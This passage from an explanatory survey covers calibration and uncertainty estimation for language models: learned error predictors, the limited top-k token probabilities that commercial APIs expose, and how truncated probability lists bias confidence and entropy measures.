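The trained predictors worked about equally well across subjects, including the social sciences, which were almost absent from the training data. They gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than an untrained prompt did. Transfer from multiple-choice questions to free answers was harder than the reverse, but still worked when training adjusted the model itself rather than just a small classifier on top of it.

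Part of this skill is probably knowing which topics are difficult. Kapoor and colleagues trained one version of the predictor with the original marks but replaced the model's answers with unrelated wrong ones, so that only the questions could help predict the marks. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than the version trained on the real answers. A predictor doesn't have to come from the model it judges. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

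### Token probabilities through commercial interfaces

Likelihood-based scores require token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Others return them only for a short list of the most likely tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI models gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens at each position. Access can change with each new model, so anyone using these scores should check the provider's current documentation. For reasoning models, they should also check whether the interface returns probabilities for the reasoning or only for the final answer, because the answer's tokens often have probabilities close to 1 even when the answer is wrong.

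A short list of the most likely tokens usually contains most of the probability. In *HALT* (2026), the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of it across 12 models. But even a list of 200 tokens can omit some answer options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found every option letter in such a list for only 78.6% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The missing letters had so little probability that leaving them out barely changed the measured confidence. Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1 changed it more.

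Entropy is more sensitive to missing tokens. Suppose the top 20 tokens hold 95% of the probability and have an entropy of 1.0 after rescaling. If the other 5% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, the full entropy is 1.61, so using only the list would underestimate the model's uncertainty by more than a third. This case is extreme, and the error matters less for ranking answers if it is similar for all of them. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) warns that short lists can also exaggerate changes from one token to the next, but found that a score combining entropy with such changes was about equally good at separating right from wrong reasoning once the list was moderately long.
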